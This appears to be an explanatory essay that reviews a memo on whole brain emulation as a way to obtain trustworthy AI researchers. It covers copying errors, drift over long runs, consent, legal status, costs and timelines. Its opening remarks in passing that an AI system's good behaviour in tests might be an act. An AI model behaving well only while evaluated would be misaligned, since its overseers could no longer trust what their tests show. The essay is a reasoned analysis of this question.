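An accurate copy of a person would start with that person's values, so developers would not have to train those values in. They could also choose someone whose conduct colleagues had observed for decades, whereas an AI system's good behaviour in tests might be an act. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against the research but accepts that an emulated person would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense".

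This argument depends on an accurate copy. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood, memory and personality, as antidepressants and sedatives do. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the memo suggests errors in the learning rules may be more dangerous than missing connections. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal in its first conversation and then change over months. The memo warns that it could turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

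Before the scan, the researcher could record private memories, opinions and solutions to unfamiliar problems. Testers could then compare these with the emulation's answers. To check for slow changes, they would have to run the emulation for a long time. At 5 times human speed, it would experience a year in about ten weeks, but even if it remained stable for that year, it might not remain stable for 25 years.

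Even a perfect copy would live under unusual strain. At ten times human speed, an hour's conversation with someone outside would last ten hours for the emulated person, and a two-week wait for reviewers would feel like twenty weeks. The testers could slow the emulation down for conversations and pause it during waits, if the person agreed. Several emulated people could also keep each other company. Even with these measures, a good record in ordinary life would be limited evidence of how someone would behave once they could copy and alter their own mind.

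Later modifications would weaken the argument further. Developers might want to remove tiredness, improve memory or make the person much more intelligent. Each change would make the original person's record less relevant, and the memo predicts that the effects would be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI system that people designed. The trust argument is therefore strongest for an unmodified copy of a well-known person. Schons instead expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. Such an emulation would have no personal record to judge it by and might have to learn alignment research from scratch.

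Partial results could also speed up AI. If scientists discovered how brains learn so efficiently, an AI company could use the discovery long before anyone emulated a person. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring it forward by about three months, which would matter in a close race.

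### Consent and moral standing

Developers who trust an emulation because it is a person also have to consider what they owe it. *Biostasis* describes a dispute about whether an emulation would have experiences. Some researchers think it would be enough to reproduce how the relevant parts of the brain respond to their inputs. Others think the physical parts must interact as they do in a brain, which might require special hardware. Asking the emulation would not settle this, since an accurate copy would describe its feelings as the original did. If it might be able to suffer, the safe course is to give it the same protections as a human research subject.

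The original person would have to consent before the scan, which would kill them if they were still alive. Killing a consenting volunteer is a crime in most countries, so a lawful programme would probably have to preserve and scan people who had died of other causes. They would need to have consented to being copied, paused and run at different speeds, and to the risk of waking up with a damaged mind. The emulated person might later change their mind, so each copy would need a way to refuse work and appeal to somebody outside the project.

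Today's law treats software as property, which would let the owner of the computer copy or delete the emulated person. Before anyone ran a human emulation, governments would need to change this and decide who could authorise new copies. The project would also need money to keep running the person after the research ended, because deleting researchers when the funding ran out would be unacceptable. At the memo's prices, running one emulation at normal speed would cost about $350 million a year.

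Testing has a similar problem, because early emulations that went wrong might be people who were confused or in pain. Scientists should therefore not emulate a human until their emulated animals have learned and behaved normally over long periods, even if this delays the project by years.

### When it might be possible

The median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Respondents disagreed about which physical features store memories, which is a good reason to expect slow progress.

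Schons is more optimistic because mapping has become much cheaper. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, has cut the human labour of correcting neuron maps about 80-fold. He thinks scientists could emulate a fly or young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Children selected as embryos in 2027 would also begin research around the late 2040s. However, his estimate is for emulating a generic human brain, and copying a particular researcher would be harder.

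Stanford University plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. The model will be a simulation rather than an emulation unless it also reproduces how the parts of a real brain work.

AI researchers could make emulation possible sooner by tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing the software. Schons doubts this would shorten the whole project much, because people or robots still have to process brain tissue and chemical reactions take time. The memo suggests that superintelligent AI could reduce the wait to about six months if everything went right the first time, and more realistically to over a year. Even then, scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes,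 and lab-grown neurons would need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.

But AI systems that capable would already pose the danger that emulated researchers were meant to prevent. Emulation could help only if governments stopped AI development at a level where the systems were useful but still safe, and then waited for the scans and tests. The memo puts the chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to such a halt at about 1%, which is little more than a guess. It also estimates that spending $100 million now would shorten the wait for emulation after advanced AI arrives by only about nine days.

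Schons thinks a similar sum could pay for the fly or fish project. If the emulated animal could learn and remember as a real one does, scientists would have their first good evidence that they can solve the learning problem. If it could not, a plan that relied on emulated people would have no sound basis.
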